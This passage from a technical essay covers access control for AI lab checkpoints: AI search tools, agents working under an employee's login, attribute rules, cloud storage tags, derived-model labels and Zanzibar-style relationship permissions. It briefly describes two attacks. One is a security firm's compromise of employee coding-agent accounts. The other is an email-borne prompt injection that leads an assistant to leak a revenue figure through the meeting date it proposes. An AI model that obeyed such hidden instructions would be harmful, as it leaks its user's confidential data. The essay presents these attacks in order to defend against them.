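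The complaint also contains allegations about Alfozan's searches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the prosecutors' press release, reports that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners met. Reuters, citing a court filing, reported that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly used it to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

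The case has not gone to trial, and Alfozan is presumed innocent. The charge concerns eavesdropping, not theft of trade secrets. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations on his computer, many of which include discussion of "what may be trade secrets". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets or for speculation that he was acting as a Saudi agent. A magistrate judge approved his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that they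 would argue the motion on December 3. Jury selection begins on January 20, 2027.

File permissions could not have kept a recorder out of a conference room. Whatever a jury decides about the recorder, the alleged searches are more relevant to access control, because any employee of a company with a similar tool could run similar ones.

### AI search and the breadth of a role

Suppose a role in the example lab gives access to 100,000 internal documents. A person who spent one minute on each would need about ten months of working time to get through them. That effort limited what an insider could learn from a broad role, though administrators may never have thought of it as a security measure. An AI search tool removes most of the effort without changing any permissions. Reuters similarly wrote that OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers in the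 past, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this kind of protection as "work factor", the effort needed to get around a safeguard compared with the attacker's resources. If a safeguard depends on tedium, better tools lower its work factor, so a lab that gives its staff better search tools should reconsider its broadest access roles at the same time.

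It is safer for the tool to search with the permissions of the person asking, so that it leaves out documents they couldn't open directly. If the tool instead uses an account that can read everything and then filters its answers, a filtering mistake exposes files the employee was never allowed to see. Even the safer design makes it easier for employees to find what they can already open. If the tool in the Alfozan case showed him only what his account could already open, every permission check worked correctly.

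Search also makes it easier to combine facts that are harmless separately. Most employees have a good reason to look up a room's capacity or a colleague's calendar, but someone could combine such details to work out where and when to listen to a confidential meeting. In the example lab, someone could use the same method to find out who approves exports and which approvers are on holiday. An access rule that checks one document at a time can't prevent this, because each answer is legitimate on its own.

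Questions typed into a search tool can leave better evidence than browsing does, because a log of them may show why an employee looked at a calendar as well as the fact that they did. The complaint quotes some of Alfozan's alleged questions word for word, including "can you list today's meeting in this room", which suggests that investigators had a record of them. Bot Mutiny, citing the BBC, dates the questions from August 17 to September 16, about two weeks before OpenAI found the device. A lab could review such logs for unusual patterns, but false alarms would be common because many innocent people ask where a meeting is.

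### Agents under an employee's login

An AI agent that works under an employee's login has all of that employee's rights, and it can both search and act on what it finds. Suppose the example lab keeps its code in one repository and Ines asks a coding agent to repair a data loader in project B. The agent needs only project B's code but can read the code for all 20 projects. It may also keep that access after the repair, so Ines, or anyone who takes over her account, could use it again through the agent.

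*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, compromised OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's internal monorepo through one employee's coding-agent environment in less than 72 hours. They opened one harmless pull request (a proposed code change) and stopped without reading OpenAI's source code. The researchers noted that employees can also connect their agents to services such as Slack and email, so a stolen account could in theory reach much further.

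Reading and changing code need separate limits. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, several people had to approve a change to infrastructure code before it reached the deployment branch, the version that runs. This rule can stop a hijacked agent from altering live systems by itself, but it doesn't restrict what the agent reads.

The rights an agent needs for a task can be hard to predict. A data-loader repair has obvious boundaries, but an agent investigating why a model's scores fell may have a legitimate reason to open almost any project's code. The lab could start the agent with few rights and let it request more, with each grant expiring after a few hours. But if Ines alone approves these requests, she will probably start agreeing to them without much thought. It makes sense for her to approve access to ordinary code and for someone else to handle requests for tier 3 material.

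### Openness and compartments

People who favor an open repository argue that it makes everyone faster. An engineer can reuse another team's code without asking permission, or correct a shared function and everything that depends on it in a single change. Coding agents strengthen this argument because they are more useful when they can trace a problem across projects. OpenAI's 2024 post also said researchers needed enough access to be productive. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI as a researcher in April 2026, described the commercial pressure more bluntly, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

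Waiting for approval can slow research considerably. Suppose each researcher in the example lab needs something from another project twice a week and waits four hours for approval. Together they would wait 1,600 hours, or 20 percent of the lab's 8,000 weekly working hours. They would do other work in the meantime, so the true loss would be smaller, but they might still resent the system or share files informally to avoid it. With an average wait of ten minutes, the total falls to about 67 hours, so much of the slowdown depends on how quickly approvers answer.

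Compartments limit people to the material their work requires, and supporters argue that this reduces what a compromised account exposes. In an open repository of 20 projects, one such account exposes them all. If the average researcher needs three, compartments cut the average exposure to 15 percent of the projects. The employees who complained at OpenAI argued along similar lines, warning that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, drew the same lesson from the alleged recording. The Hacktron intrusion is better evidence for compartments, because it went through an account whose access a narrower role could have limited.

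How tightly to restrict access depends on the material. Few people need to read weight files directly, so restricting them barely hinders shared work. General-purpose tools are better left open, since many teams use them and a thief gains little from them. Training methods are harder to decide on, because the details that most help a colleague on another project would also help a competitor. AI search strengthens the case for compartmentalizing these methods, provided that approvals are fast. OpenAI's reply to Reuters describes a similar division, although the five sources' account suggests that too much sensitive material was left open.

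OpenAI has also said that it is reducing standing privileges, which are rights that stay in force even when no one is using them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, after a security incident involving OpenAI's own models, the company reconfigured its research environments to reduce these privileges and remove potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI said the wider effort to raise security standards in those environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which supports the claim that security slows research down. The announcement also implies that much standing access had remained despite the expiring grants of 2024.

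## Attribute rules and sensitivity labels on stored checkpoints

People still have to grant, renew and remove expiring roles like OpenAI's. Attribute-based access control replaces much of that work with rules that the decision point evaluates against current records at every request. When Ines changes projects, somebody updates her project in the records, and the same rules then produce different access decisions for her.

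### The model and four rules

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, the NIST guide that also supplied the definitions of subject and object used earlier, describe a decision with four inputs:

f(subject attributes, object attributes, action, environment attributes) → allow or deny

An attribute is a name with a value, such as "tier = 3". Environment attributes describe the circumstances of a request, such as the time or the current threat level, rather than the person or the file. Access control lists and roles are special cases of attribute-based access control, since a list tests only "identity" and a role system tests only "role". An administrator can write an attribute rule without knowing who will make requests or which files will exist.

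The example lab could replace its 240 project roles with four rules, which an engine such as OPA or Cedar would evaluate:

- The read rule lets a person read a checkpoint if their current project owns it, their clearance is at least its tier, and they are using a managed device (one that the lab configures and monitors).
- The save rule lets a person save a new checkpoint if they may read every model it comes from, and if the same request sets its owner, tier and date.
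- The transfer rule lets the transfer service move, export or delete a checkpoint if it holds an approved request for that action. For a move or an export, the security team must also have cleared the destination for the checkpoint's tier.
- The leaver rule lets a former project member read checkpoints made before they left, until an end date in the project registry. The clearance and device conditions still apply.

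The read rule denies the interpretability request because the frontier checkpoint belongs to the pretraining project and the researcher works on another project. Adding her to the pretraining project would give her access to all its checkpoints. The lab could instead add a "shared with" attribute to this one checkpoint and extend the read rule to check that attribute. She would then receive a full copy, as she would under role-based access control.

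Attribute rules handle fine-tuning better than roles do because a new checkpoint has an owner and a tier from the moment the job saves it. The read rule covers it immediately, and no administrator has to write a permission. The transfer rule can also check the destination, which a role's pair of operation and object can't do. A second cluster cleared for tier 3 qualifies, but an evaluator's server cleared for tier 2 doesn't, even if somebody approved the export. Deletion needs an approved request that names the checkpoint.

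When the project registry records that Ines has moved to project B, she loses write access to project A at her next request. The leaver rule still gives her access to the older results she needs, and if her paper's deadline slips, project A's lead can extend that access by changing one date.

Four rules are much easier to review than 240 roles, and a new project requires no new rules, whereas it would require 12 new roles. But the rules depend on 3,600 attribute values that the lab has to keep correct: two for each of 200 people, three for each of 1,000 checkpoints and one for each of 200 devices.

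### Who vouches for each attribute

| Attribute | Source | Who vouches for it | A likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | HR records | HR staff | A contractor's departure reaches the records late |
| Current project, end dates | Project registry | Project leads | Nobody removes a person who has moved |
| Clearance | Security team's list | Security team | A temporary clearance outlasts its purpose |
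| Device state | Device-management software | The device's latest report | A laptop hasn't reported for a week |
| Owner, tier and date | Tags on the stored files | The job that saved the checkpoint | The job reused settings from an older run |

The read rule uses five attributes: the person's project and clearance, the checkpoint's owner and tier, and the device's state. If each attribute is correct 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, about 5 percent of decisions use at least one wrong value. Researchers will complain when an error locks them out, but they probably won't report one that gives them access they shouldn't have.

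Stale values are a particular problem when someone leaves on bad terms. Suppose the decision point copies HR records every night at midnight and the lab dismisses a researcher at 9 a.m. The researcher still counts as an employee under the rules for another 15 hours, long enough to copy the frontier checkpoint more than 30 times. The lab should disable the account directly instead of waiting for the attribute to change.

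Hu and colleagues suggest attaching information to each attribute, such as how recent its value is and how much to trust whoever supplied it. The read rule could then require a device report from the past 24 hours for tier 3. This makes the rule safer, but a fault in the device-management server would lock everyone out of tier 3 within a day.

Attribute rules also let more people grant access. A project lead who adds a colleague to the registry gives that person access to every project checkpoint their clearance allows. The lab therefore has to monitor project leads and HR staff, who may not think of their records as security settings, as well as the few administrators it would monitor under a role-based system.

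### Tags in cloud storage

Cloud storage services hold object attributes as tags. Microsoft's *Allow read access to blobs based on tags and custom security attributes* gives a rule for its Azure cloud service that resembles the first part of the read rule. In its example, Brenda, whose project attribute is "Baker", can read only blobs (Azure's term for stored files) with the project tag "Baker". Azure rules can also test the environment. One in *Example Azure role assignment conditions for Blob Storage* lets people read highly sensitive blobs only over a private network link.

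A lab using Amazon's cloud, AWS, can tag whole buckets or single files. AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* announced access rules based on bucket tags in November 2025. These rules suit checkpoints well, since one tag can cover a thousand files. The example lab would need at most 60 buckets, one for each combination of project and tier. But a file saved to the wrong bucket gets the wrong label.

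Bucket-tag rules are off by default, according to AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets*, and an administrator must enable them for each bucket. Until then, a rule that denies access to buckets tagged tier 3 has no effect. A rule that allows access only to buckets with the right tag is safer, because it grants nothing while the feature is off.

Tags on individual files are more precise but have limits. AWS allows up to ten tags per file, according to *Tagging your objects*. If the lab uses three for owner, tier and date, it has seven left to list other projects that share the file, at one tag per project. AWS's *Tagging and access control policies* states that a policy can't use a file's existing tags to decide who may overwrite or delete it. The lab would have to control deletion by bucket or let only the transfer service delete files.

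Changing a label is harder when a checkpoint has many files. To raise a checkpoint of 1,000 files from tier 2 to tier 3, the lab must replace 1,000 tag sets. AWS can run this as one batch job and report the results, but each file keeps its old tier until the job reaches it. If 30 changes fail, 60 GB of a 2 TB checkpoint stays open to people with tier 2 clearance. Each change also replaces a file's whole tag set, so a script that adds "reviewed = yes" without first reading the existing tags erases the tier.

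On Azure, retagging a blob doesn't change the tags on its earlier versions, and Microsoft notes that searches by tag leave those versions out. New tags also may not appear in searches right away, according to Microsoft's *Get Blob Tags*. Relabeling from a separate list of every file and version is therefore safer. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, which the lab could extend to research checkpoints.

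### Copying and changing tags

AWS has no separate copy permission and authorizes a copy as a read of the source and a write to the destination. An ordinary copy on AWS keeps the file's tags by default. Microsoft's *Security considerations for Azure role assignment conditions in Azure Blob Storage* warns that a copy on Azure does not. A script that preserves labels on AWS may therefore drop them on Azure.

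Large files can also lose their labels when copied. A single AWS copy command handles at most 5 GB, according to AWS's *copy-object*, and larger files need a multipart copy. The frontier checkpoint's 2 GB files fit within the limit, but if the lab had saved it as 200 files of 10 GB, each would need a multipart copy. In a multipart copy, version 1 of the AWS command-line tool transfers none of the file's properties, whereas version 2 transfers all its tags. Two researchers who run the same command on the same file can therefore produce copies with different labels if they use different versions of the tool.

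Some storage can't hold file tags. AWS directory buckets, which are designed for fast access, don't allow tags on their files, and Azure doesn't support blob tags on accounts that use its hierarchical folder system. A lab that moves a checkpoint to such storage for a training run has to rely on rules for the whole bucket or container.

Anyone who can change the tags that a rule checks can grant access. If Ines's new colleagues on project B can edit tags, one of them can change a checkpoint's owner tag from A to B, read the checkpoint, and change the tag back. Microsoft's security page warns about this and advises restricting the permission to write tags. It also recommends requiring tags in the same request that writes the data, so that no file is ever unlabeled.

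Permissions to change tags are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Using tags with S3 general purpose buckets* describes one example policy as letting people change a bucket's tags only if its project tag matches their own. The policy as printed checks only the *names* of the tags in the request, so anyone who holds it can set the project tag of any bucket in the account to any value. The example lab should let only its job service and a small labelling team write tags, and have AWS notify the security team whenever a file's tags change.

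### The Microsoft storage link

The storage service doesn't check every request against tag rules. Azure also accepts a shared access signature (SAS), a signed link that works for anyone who has it. To make the most common kind, a user chooses which data the link covers, what its holder may do and when it expires, and the user's browser signs those choices with the storage account's key. The storage service checks the signature and the link's terms but doesn't identify the holder, so the holder's role and clearance don't affect access.

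In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a link in a public code repository so that others could download image-recognition models. The link gave access to their entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how the security company found the link in June 2023. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. An administrator who inspected the account would still have seen it listed as private.

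The link also let anyone who had it overwrite and delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in files that outsiders were downloading from Microsoft.

The link was set to expire on October 5, 2021, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051. Expiry dates force a periodic review only if somebody other than the user has to approve the renewal, as in OpenAI's system.

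Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data, and revoked it two days after Wiz's report. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link earlier, but the company had wrongly recorded the finding as a false alarm. Wiz criticized this kind of link because Azure keeps no record of its creation, and administrators can't revoke one without replacing the account's key, which breaks every other link signed with that key. Trend Micro also investigated over-permissive storage links with Microsoft, so this wasn't the only case.

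Microsoft has since widened its scanning of public code to flag any link that lasts too long or grants too much access. Administrators can now set a maximum lifetime and have Azure block links that exceed it, although by default Azure only logs them (Microsoft, *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*). In February 2026, Microsoft announced on its storage blog a preview of links that work only for one named person, who has to log in (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). Two months later, it introduced links limited to one folder.

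These options would help a lab that turns them on, but by default Microsoft still accepts requests signed with the account key, so a researcher who has that key could make much the same link today. The example lab should disable account keys and export checkpoints from a separate account that holds nothing else, as Wiz recommends for external sharing. Short link lifetimes protect weights less than most data, because the one-hour limit Microsoft advises is long enough to copy the frontier checkpoint twice.

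### Labels for what comes from a model

A label on the frontier checkpoint achieves little if a researcher can produce an unlabelled equivalent. A simple default is to give anything derived from labelled material the highest tier among its inputs, and to open it only to people who may read all of them:

tier(new) = max(tier of each input)

readers(new) = intersection of the readers of each input

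| Derived object | What it carries over | When the lab might lower its tier |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Nearly all of the original's abilities, plus traces of the new data | Rarely |
| Adapter (a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model) | Traces of its training data; of little use without the base model | After checking the data, if the file stays separate from the base model |
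| Quantized copy (weights rounded to fewer bits) | Most of the original's abilities, in a smaller file | Never below the original |
| Distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers) | Some of the original's abilities, but none of its weights | After testing what it can do |
| Logs and recorded internal values | Prompts, answers and any documents in them | After removing sensitive text, or for summary statistics |

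Distillation is the hardest case to track. A researcher might save a million of the frontier model's answers as text and train a small model on them a month later. The storage service then holds two files that look unrelated, and only the job records connect them. If the researcher pastes the answers into an untagged folder, that connection is lost. Preventing this requires labels that continue to restrict people after they have read labeled data.

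The default also labels too much material tier 3. A benchmark score comes from the frontier checkpoint, so under the formula a chart of scores would be as restricted as the weights. Some people therefore need authority to lower labels. They should not be the people who want to share the material, because lowering a label opens the material to everyone on the owning project who has the lower clearance.

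### A fine-tuned model and its readers

In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) apply the same intersection to training documents. They argue that a person should have access to a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to tune it, because models can repeat or paraphrase their training data. If a company tunes a model on confidential HR files and gives it to Bob, who can't open those files, he may learn their contents by asking the model questions.

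The rule shrinks the set of readers quickly. Suppose each of the lab's 200 researchers can read the documents of 3 of its 20 projects, chosen at random. The expected numbers of people who may use a model are:

- tuned on one project's documents: 200 × 3/20 = 30
- tuned on two projects' documents: 200 × (3 × 2)/(20 × 19) ≈ 3
- tuned on three projects' documents: 200 × (3 × 2 × 1)/(20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.2

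People tend to work on related topics, so real projects overlap more than random ones and the true figures would be higher. Even so, a model tuned on everything the lab has written might have no permitted users.

The lab could start from the readers instead. If an administrator names the group that should use the model, software scans the documents once and keeps those everyone in the group may read. If nobody names a group, Bhatt and colleagues treat the access lists as a graph that links each document to its readers. They look for a *biclique*, a set of documents and a set of people in which every person may read every document. Finding the biclique with the most document–reader pairs is NP-complete, so exact methods can be very slow on large graphs. Their shortcut tries each distinct access list as the group, collects the documents that group can read, adds anyone else who can read them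 all, and keeps the result with the most pairs. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

Counting user-document pairs can favour a general model over a more specialised one. Say that all 200 researchers may read 1,000 general documents, and 40 of them may also read 3,000 technical ones. A model for everyone has 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 pairs, and a model for the 40 has 40 × 4,000 = 160,000. The method selects the general model, even if the technical documents were the reason for tuning one. Bhatt and colleagues suggest a future extension that gives more weight to important documents or users.

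They prefer strict rules because the alternatives offer only probabilistic protection. A filter on the model's answers can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from a document he may not open. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single document, gives a weaker guarantee for groups of documents. A privacy parameter of ε for one document grows to kε for k related ones, so the method offers little protection for a whole department's files.

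The drawback is that one restricted document among 10,000 counts as much as 10,000 restricted documents. That seems reasonable for tier 3 material, where a single leaked training method could matter. For ordinary project notes, the lab would probably do better to remove the most sensitive files and accept some risk of leakage. The paper's rule also assumes a publicly available base model. If the lab fine-tunes its frontier checkpoint instead, users need clearance for that checkpoint too.

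Bhatt and colleagues extend the rule to assistants that look up documents while answering. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches it. Alice's assistant finds the figure, $7 million, and drafts a reply proposing May 7. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. Under their rule, the assistant could use the revenue document only if Bob may read it too, or if Alice explicitly agrees.

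The paper leaves open how to handle changes to access lists. When Ines loses access to project A's documents, she should also lose access to every model tuned on them. The lab would have to keep each model's list of training documents for as long as the model exists, and recompute who may use the model whenever access to one of those documents changes.

### "Who can read this file?"

An access control list directly shows who can access a checkpoint. Under attribute rules, a program has to evaluate the rules for each person, which is easy for a lab of 200 people. But the result may include conditions, such as "Ines, on a managed device, until June 30". An auditor who wants a plain list can assume that every device and time condition is met. That list will be too long, but it will include everyone the rules could admit.

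After a leak, investigators may want to know who could have read the checkpoint on a particular day in March, which is harder to determine than who can read it now. They can't find this out from a project registry that overwrites old entries, so the lab needs to keep dated copies of its attributes as well as its rules. Access logs help, but they only show who actually read the file.

A complete list of a checkpoint's readers also includes people who could give themselves access by changing a tag, a registry entry or a rule. The lab can list those people if it keeps the permissions to make such changes in one place. It can't list everyone who holds a signed storage link, so it can't know every reader on an Azure account that still accepts account keys, however carefully it maintains its attributes.

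## Google's Zanzibar and permissions derived from project relationships

An attribute rule compares separate values, such as the project in Ines's record and the owner tag on a checkpoint. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) instead stores links, for example that Ines belongs to project A and that project A ran the job that saved the checkpoint. She may read the checkpoint if an approved chain of links connects her to it.

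### From social networks to research projects

Carrie Gates coined the term "relationship-based access control" in *Access Control Requirements for Web 2.0 Security and Privacy*, a 2007 IEEE workshop paper. Gates argued that Web 2.0 sites, where users post most of the material, needed access control "based on interpersonal relationships". Fong (2011) formalized the idea in *Relationship-Based Access Control* and applied the model to health records.

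Fong starts from the observation that a role is a test on one person: R(u) is true if user u holds role R. A relationship is a test on a pair, such as manager(u, v), and pairs can form chains. Applying "friend" twice, for example, gives friends of friends. In the example lab, a chain could connect a checkpoint c to its readers:

readers(c) = {u : some run r saved c, some project p owns r, and u is a member of p}

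This definition covers all 20 projects, whereas roles need a separate set for each.

Chains of relationships also let people delegate access decisions. In Fong's example, a patient named Bob accepts Zoe as his family doctor, and Zoe refers him to Hannah, a cardiologist. Hannah can then open Bob's records without his express consent. Similarly, whoever adds people to project A decides who can read its checkpoints. Fong also places relationships in contexts, such as a single medical case, and the relationships end when the context closes. A context for Ines's unfinished paper would let her keep the access she needs until she submits it.

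### Tuples, rules and checks

Fong's model records relationships between people. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google service that also records relationships between people and objects, and between objects. Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and other Google products use the service to check permissions.

Zanzibar stores each link as a relation tuple, written object#relation@user. The "user" can be a person or a userset, such as project:B#member, which stands for everyone in project B. Part of the example lab might look like this, in slightly simplified notation:

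| Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `project:A#member@ines` | Ines is a member of project A |
| `run:7#project@project:A` | Training run 7 belongs to project A |
| `checkpoint:70#run@run:7` | Run 7 saved checkpoint 70 |
| `run:9#project@project:A` | Fine-tuning run 9 belongs to project A |
| `derived:90#run@run:9` | Run 9 saved checkpoint 90 |
| `derived:90#source@checkpoint:70` | Checkpoint 90 comes from checkpoint 70 |

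None of these tuples says who may read a checkpoint. That depends on the namespace configuration, which defines the relations for each type of object and the "userset rewrite rules" that derive some relations from others. A rule can use the people in stored tuples, the people who hold another relation to the same object (every editor of a document can also view it), or the people at the far end of a link (viewers of a folder can view the documents in it). It can combine these sets by union, intersection or exclusion. The lab needs three rules:

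- readers(run) = people named on the run ∪ members of its project
- readers(checkpoint) = people named on the checkpoint ∪ readers of its run
- readers(derived) = (people named on the checkpoint ∪ readers of its run) ∩ readers of its source

The intersection in the third rule means nobody can read a fine-tuned model unless they can also read the model it came from. A checkpoint merged from two models needs a differently named link to each source, because links with the same name pool their targets' readers, which would admit anyone who could read either source. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Zanzibar and its descendants do not natively handle results derived from several sources when the combination needs its own authorization.

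Without rewrite rules, a check is a short recursion. For a user U and a userset S,

CHECK(U, S) is true if a tuple puts U in S, or if a tuple puts another userset S′ in S and CHECK(U, S′) is true.

Rewrite rules add branches to this search. When Ines asks to read checkpoint 90, the check runs as follows:

1. Zanzibar looks for a tuple that names Ines as a reader of checkpoint 90, and finds none.
2. It follows the run link to run 9 and then to project A, where Ines is a member. The first half of the intersection is true.
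3. It follows the source link to checkpoint 70, then to run 7 and project A. The second half is true as well, so Zanzibar allows the request.

Zanzibar explores the branches at the same time and cancels the remaining work once the result is certain. Checking deeply nested groups this way would still be slow, so for some namespaces an index called Leopard keeps a list of every group's direct and indirect subgroups. To test whether a person is in a group, Leopard checks whether any of the groups they directly belong to are on that group's list.

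When Ines changes projects, the lab replaces `project:A#member@ines` with `project:B#member@ines`. If each project has 50 checkpoints, she loses access to 50 and gains access to 50 others. If each checkpoint had its own access list, an administrator would have to edit 100 lists.

Ines still needs project A's old results for her paper. The lab can create a group for the paper, make her its only member, and name the group as a reader of the finished runs she needs. If a run were still active, she would also gain access to anything it saved later. Removing her from the group ends all of this access at once, but Zanzibar's tuples have no expiry date, so somebody has to remember to remove her.

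### The five requests as relationships

The interpretability researcher isn't a member of the pretraining project, so no chain of relationships connects her to the frontier checkpoint. An administrator can add either her or the userset `project:interpretability#member` as a reader. Using the userset saves work when the team changes, but lets the interpretability lead give people access to the frontier weights by adding them to the team.

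For fine-tuning, the job service checks that the researcher can read the source and belongs to the project that will own the run. It then saves the new checkpoint and writes the links to its run and source. If the service crashes between these two steps, nobody can access the checkpoint, which is a safe failure. But if the project registry records that Ines has left and the matching tuple change fails, she keeps her access. Engineers call this the dual-write problem, and AuthZed's *Changelog* (2025) mentions a talk about it by an engineer at the design company Canva.

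A tuple can name the destination of a move. Before copying the frontier checkpoint, the transfer service could check for `checkpoint:frontier#destination@cluster:2`. It should delete this tuple when the transfer ends, or the same approval would allow a second copy. An export can work the same way, with the evaluator's server as the destination, but the lab's rules apply on that server only if its operator agrees to enforce them. If the evaluator needs only the model interface, the lab can grant that right to the evaluator's staff as a userset. Whoever maintains the staff list then decides which individuals may use the model.

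The exclusion operator also provides a rule that exclusive roles couldn't, that nobody may approve their own request:

approvers(request) = release approvers \ requester(request)

If the lab deletes checkpoint 70 and its tuples, checkpoint 90 becomes unreadable, because its rule requires permission to read checkpoint 70, which no longer has any readers. The lab should therefore keep a checkpoint's tuples for as long as anything derived from it exists.

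### A removed collaborator and a new checkpoint

Large permission systems keep copies of their data in many places, and some copies are out of date. Pang and colleagues call one consequence the "new enemy" problem, in which someone can open material created after they lost access.

Suppose project A's lead removes Omar, an outside collaborator, and run 7 saves checkpoint 71 a few seconds later. A server that has received the new checkpoint's link but not Omar's removal would find a complete chain from checkpoint 71 to Omar and grant him access. Zanzibar prevents this by storing its tuples in Spanner, a Google database that timestamps causally related changes in the order they happened. Each check reads the data as it stood at a single moment, so a check that includes the new link also includes the earlier removal.

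This isn't enough if run 7 saves new weights over an existing checkpoint called "latest". The links for "latest" are weeks old, so data from just before Omar's removal contains a complete and consistent chain of links to him. The storage service would then give him the new weights based on his old permission.

Zanzibar handles this case with a consistency token called a *zookie*, which encodes a timestamp:

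1. The lead removes Omar, and Zanzibar records the change at time T₀.
2. Before saving the new weights, the job service asks Zanzibar whether it may change "latest". Zanzibar checks the newest data and returns a zookie for time T₁, which is later than T₀.
3. The job service stores the zookie with the weights in a single write.
4. When Omar asks for "latest", the storage service sends the zookie with its check. Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as T₁, so it finds the removal and refuses.

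The third step is awkward for a checkpoint of 1,000 files because ordinary storage services can't replace them all in a single write. The lab could save the new files in a fresh folder, put the zookie in an index file, and make the folder readable only once the index exists.

Zookies stored this way protect only new material. Checkpoint 70 has a zookie from before Omar's removal, so he might still be able to open it until the servers receive the update. At 10 gigabits per second, a delay of 10 seconds would let him copy 12.5 GB, or less than 1 percent of a 2 TB checkpoint. A cache that kept his old permission for five minutes would let him copy 375 GB. For tier 3, the lab can save the zookie that Zanzibar returns when it records a removal and send it with every later check. Omar would then immediately lose access to old checkpoints too.

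### Scale and reliability

If every check used the newest data, Google's servers would have to communicate across continents. Zookies let Zanzibar answer most checks from nearby copies instead. Pang and colleagues report how well this worked at Google's scale.

| Measure | Reported figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Stored permissions | More than 2 trillion tuples, copied to over 30 locations | As of the 2019 paper |
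| Peak requests per second | 4.2 million checks, 8.2 million reads, 25,000 writes | Seven days in December 2018 |
| Peak time to answer a check | 3 ms at the median, 11 ms at the 95th percentile, 93 ms at the 99.9th | A seven-day sample |
| Availability | Above 99.999 percent | The three years before the paper |

The response times are for checks whose zookies were more than 10 seconds old, which outnumbered the others by about 100 to 1. The paper's abstract gives the 95th percentile as under 10 ms over three years, slightly better than the peak in the sample. The availability figure counts a request as successful if it was answered within 5 seconds, or within 15 seconds for checks that need very recent data. Google measured availability by replaying a sample of real requests, because some live requests had deadlines too short for a fair test.

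The example lab would need at most about 3,200 tuples: 200 for project membership and up to 3,000 for runs, checkpoints and sources. The median Zanzibar namespace has about 15,000. A lab therefore has little need for Google's scale, but it needs the same protection against stale permissions. It also needs a reliable permission service, because a training job restarting after a crash can't load its last checkpoint if the permission check fails to complete.

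### SpiceDB and OpenFGA in 2026

Google runs Zanzibar for its own products, so other organizations mostly use open-source systems based on the Zanzibar paper. Two of these are SpiceDB, which AuthZed develops, and OpenFGA. OpenFGA began at Auth0, an identity company that is now part of Okta, and became open source in June 2022. According to OpenFGA, it moved to the "incubating" level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used infrastructure software, on October 28, 2025. CNCF (2025) describes OpenFGA as a way to take permission logic out of individual applications.

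OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* explains that OpenFGA runs on ordinary databases such as PostgreSQL and does not reproduce Google's global architecture. That makes it practical for a lab, but it may not provide Zanzibar's consistency guarantees. The lab can test for the new enemy problem by revoking a dummy account's access, saving a checkpoint and immediately trying to read it from that account.

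Unlike the 2019 design, both successors let a relationship depend on time or other circumstances. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to limit what AI agents may do on people's behalf, chose OpenFGA for this reason. In OpenFGA, a tuple can carry a condition such as "until June 30". SpiceDB calls its conditions caveats, and AuthZed (2025) announced in December that relationships with automatic expiry dates were generally available. Either system could end Ines's access to project A on her paper's deadline without anyone deleting a tuple.

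OpenFGA also has an experimental feature called Dynamic Conditions. Ordinarily, the authorization model defines each condition and tuples supply values such as dates. Dynamic Conditions lets a tuple contain the whole expression, such as one that allows an agent to post only to one named Slack channel. This makes review harder, because every tuple can contain its own small policy. A lab could reasonably avoid the feature for tier 3.

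Conditions also make caching harder. In Zanzibar, the result of a check depends on the tuples and rules stored at a given moment, and the cache records that moment. With conditions, the result can also depend on details of the request, such as the time or the device, so the cache has to distinguish those too. Both successors have had flaws in this area. OSV's *CVE-2026-41131* (2026) describes an OpenFGA flaw in which two different requests could share a cached result, and OSV's *CVE-2026-46668* (2026) describes improper cache reuse in SpiceDB.

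GitLab's *CVE-2026-55866* (2026) describes a second SpiceDB flaw, which could make the system report conditional access as unconditional. It affected some rules that use intersections or exclusions, and only when a check ran at the same time as a search for everything a user could access. In the example lab, an auditor's search of Ines's access could have briefly let her bypass a condition on it. GitLab rates the severity as low, and AuthZed fixed the flaw in version 1.54.0. A lab that uses either system should keep it up to date and consider turning off caching for tier 3, since 200 researchers generate few checks.

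### Finding everyone who can reach a checkpoint

Under attribute rules, an auditor finds out who can read a checkpoint by evaluating the rules for each person. In a relationship system, software can start at the checkpoint and follow the links outward, and Zanzibar's Expand command returns the result as a tree of people and groups. The auditor can then see, for example, that someone has access because they belong to the project that owns run 7, and tell which link to remove.

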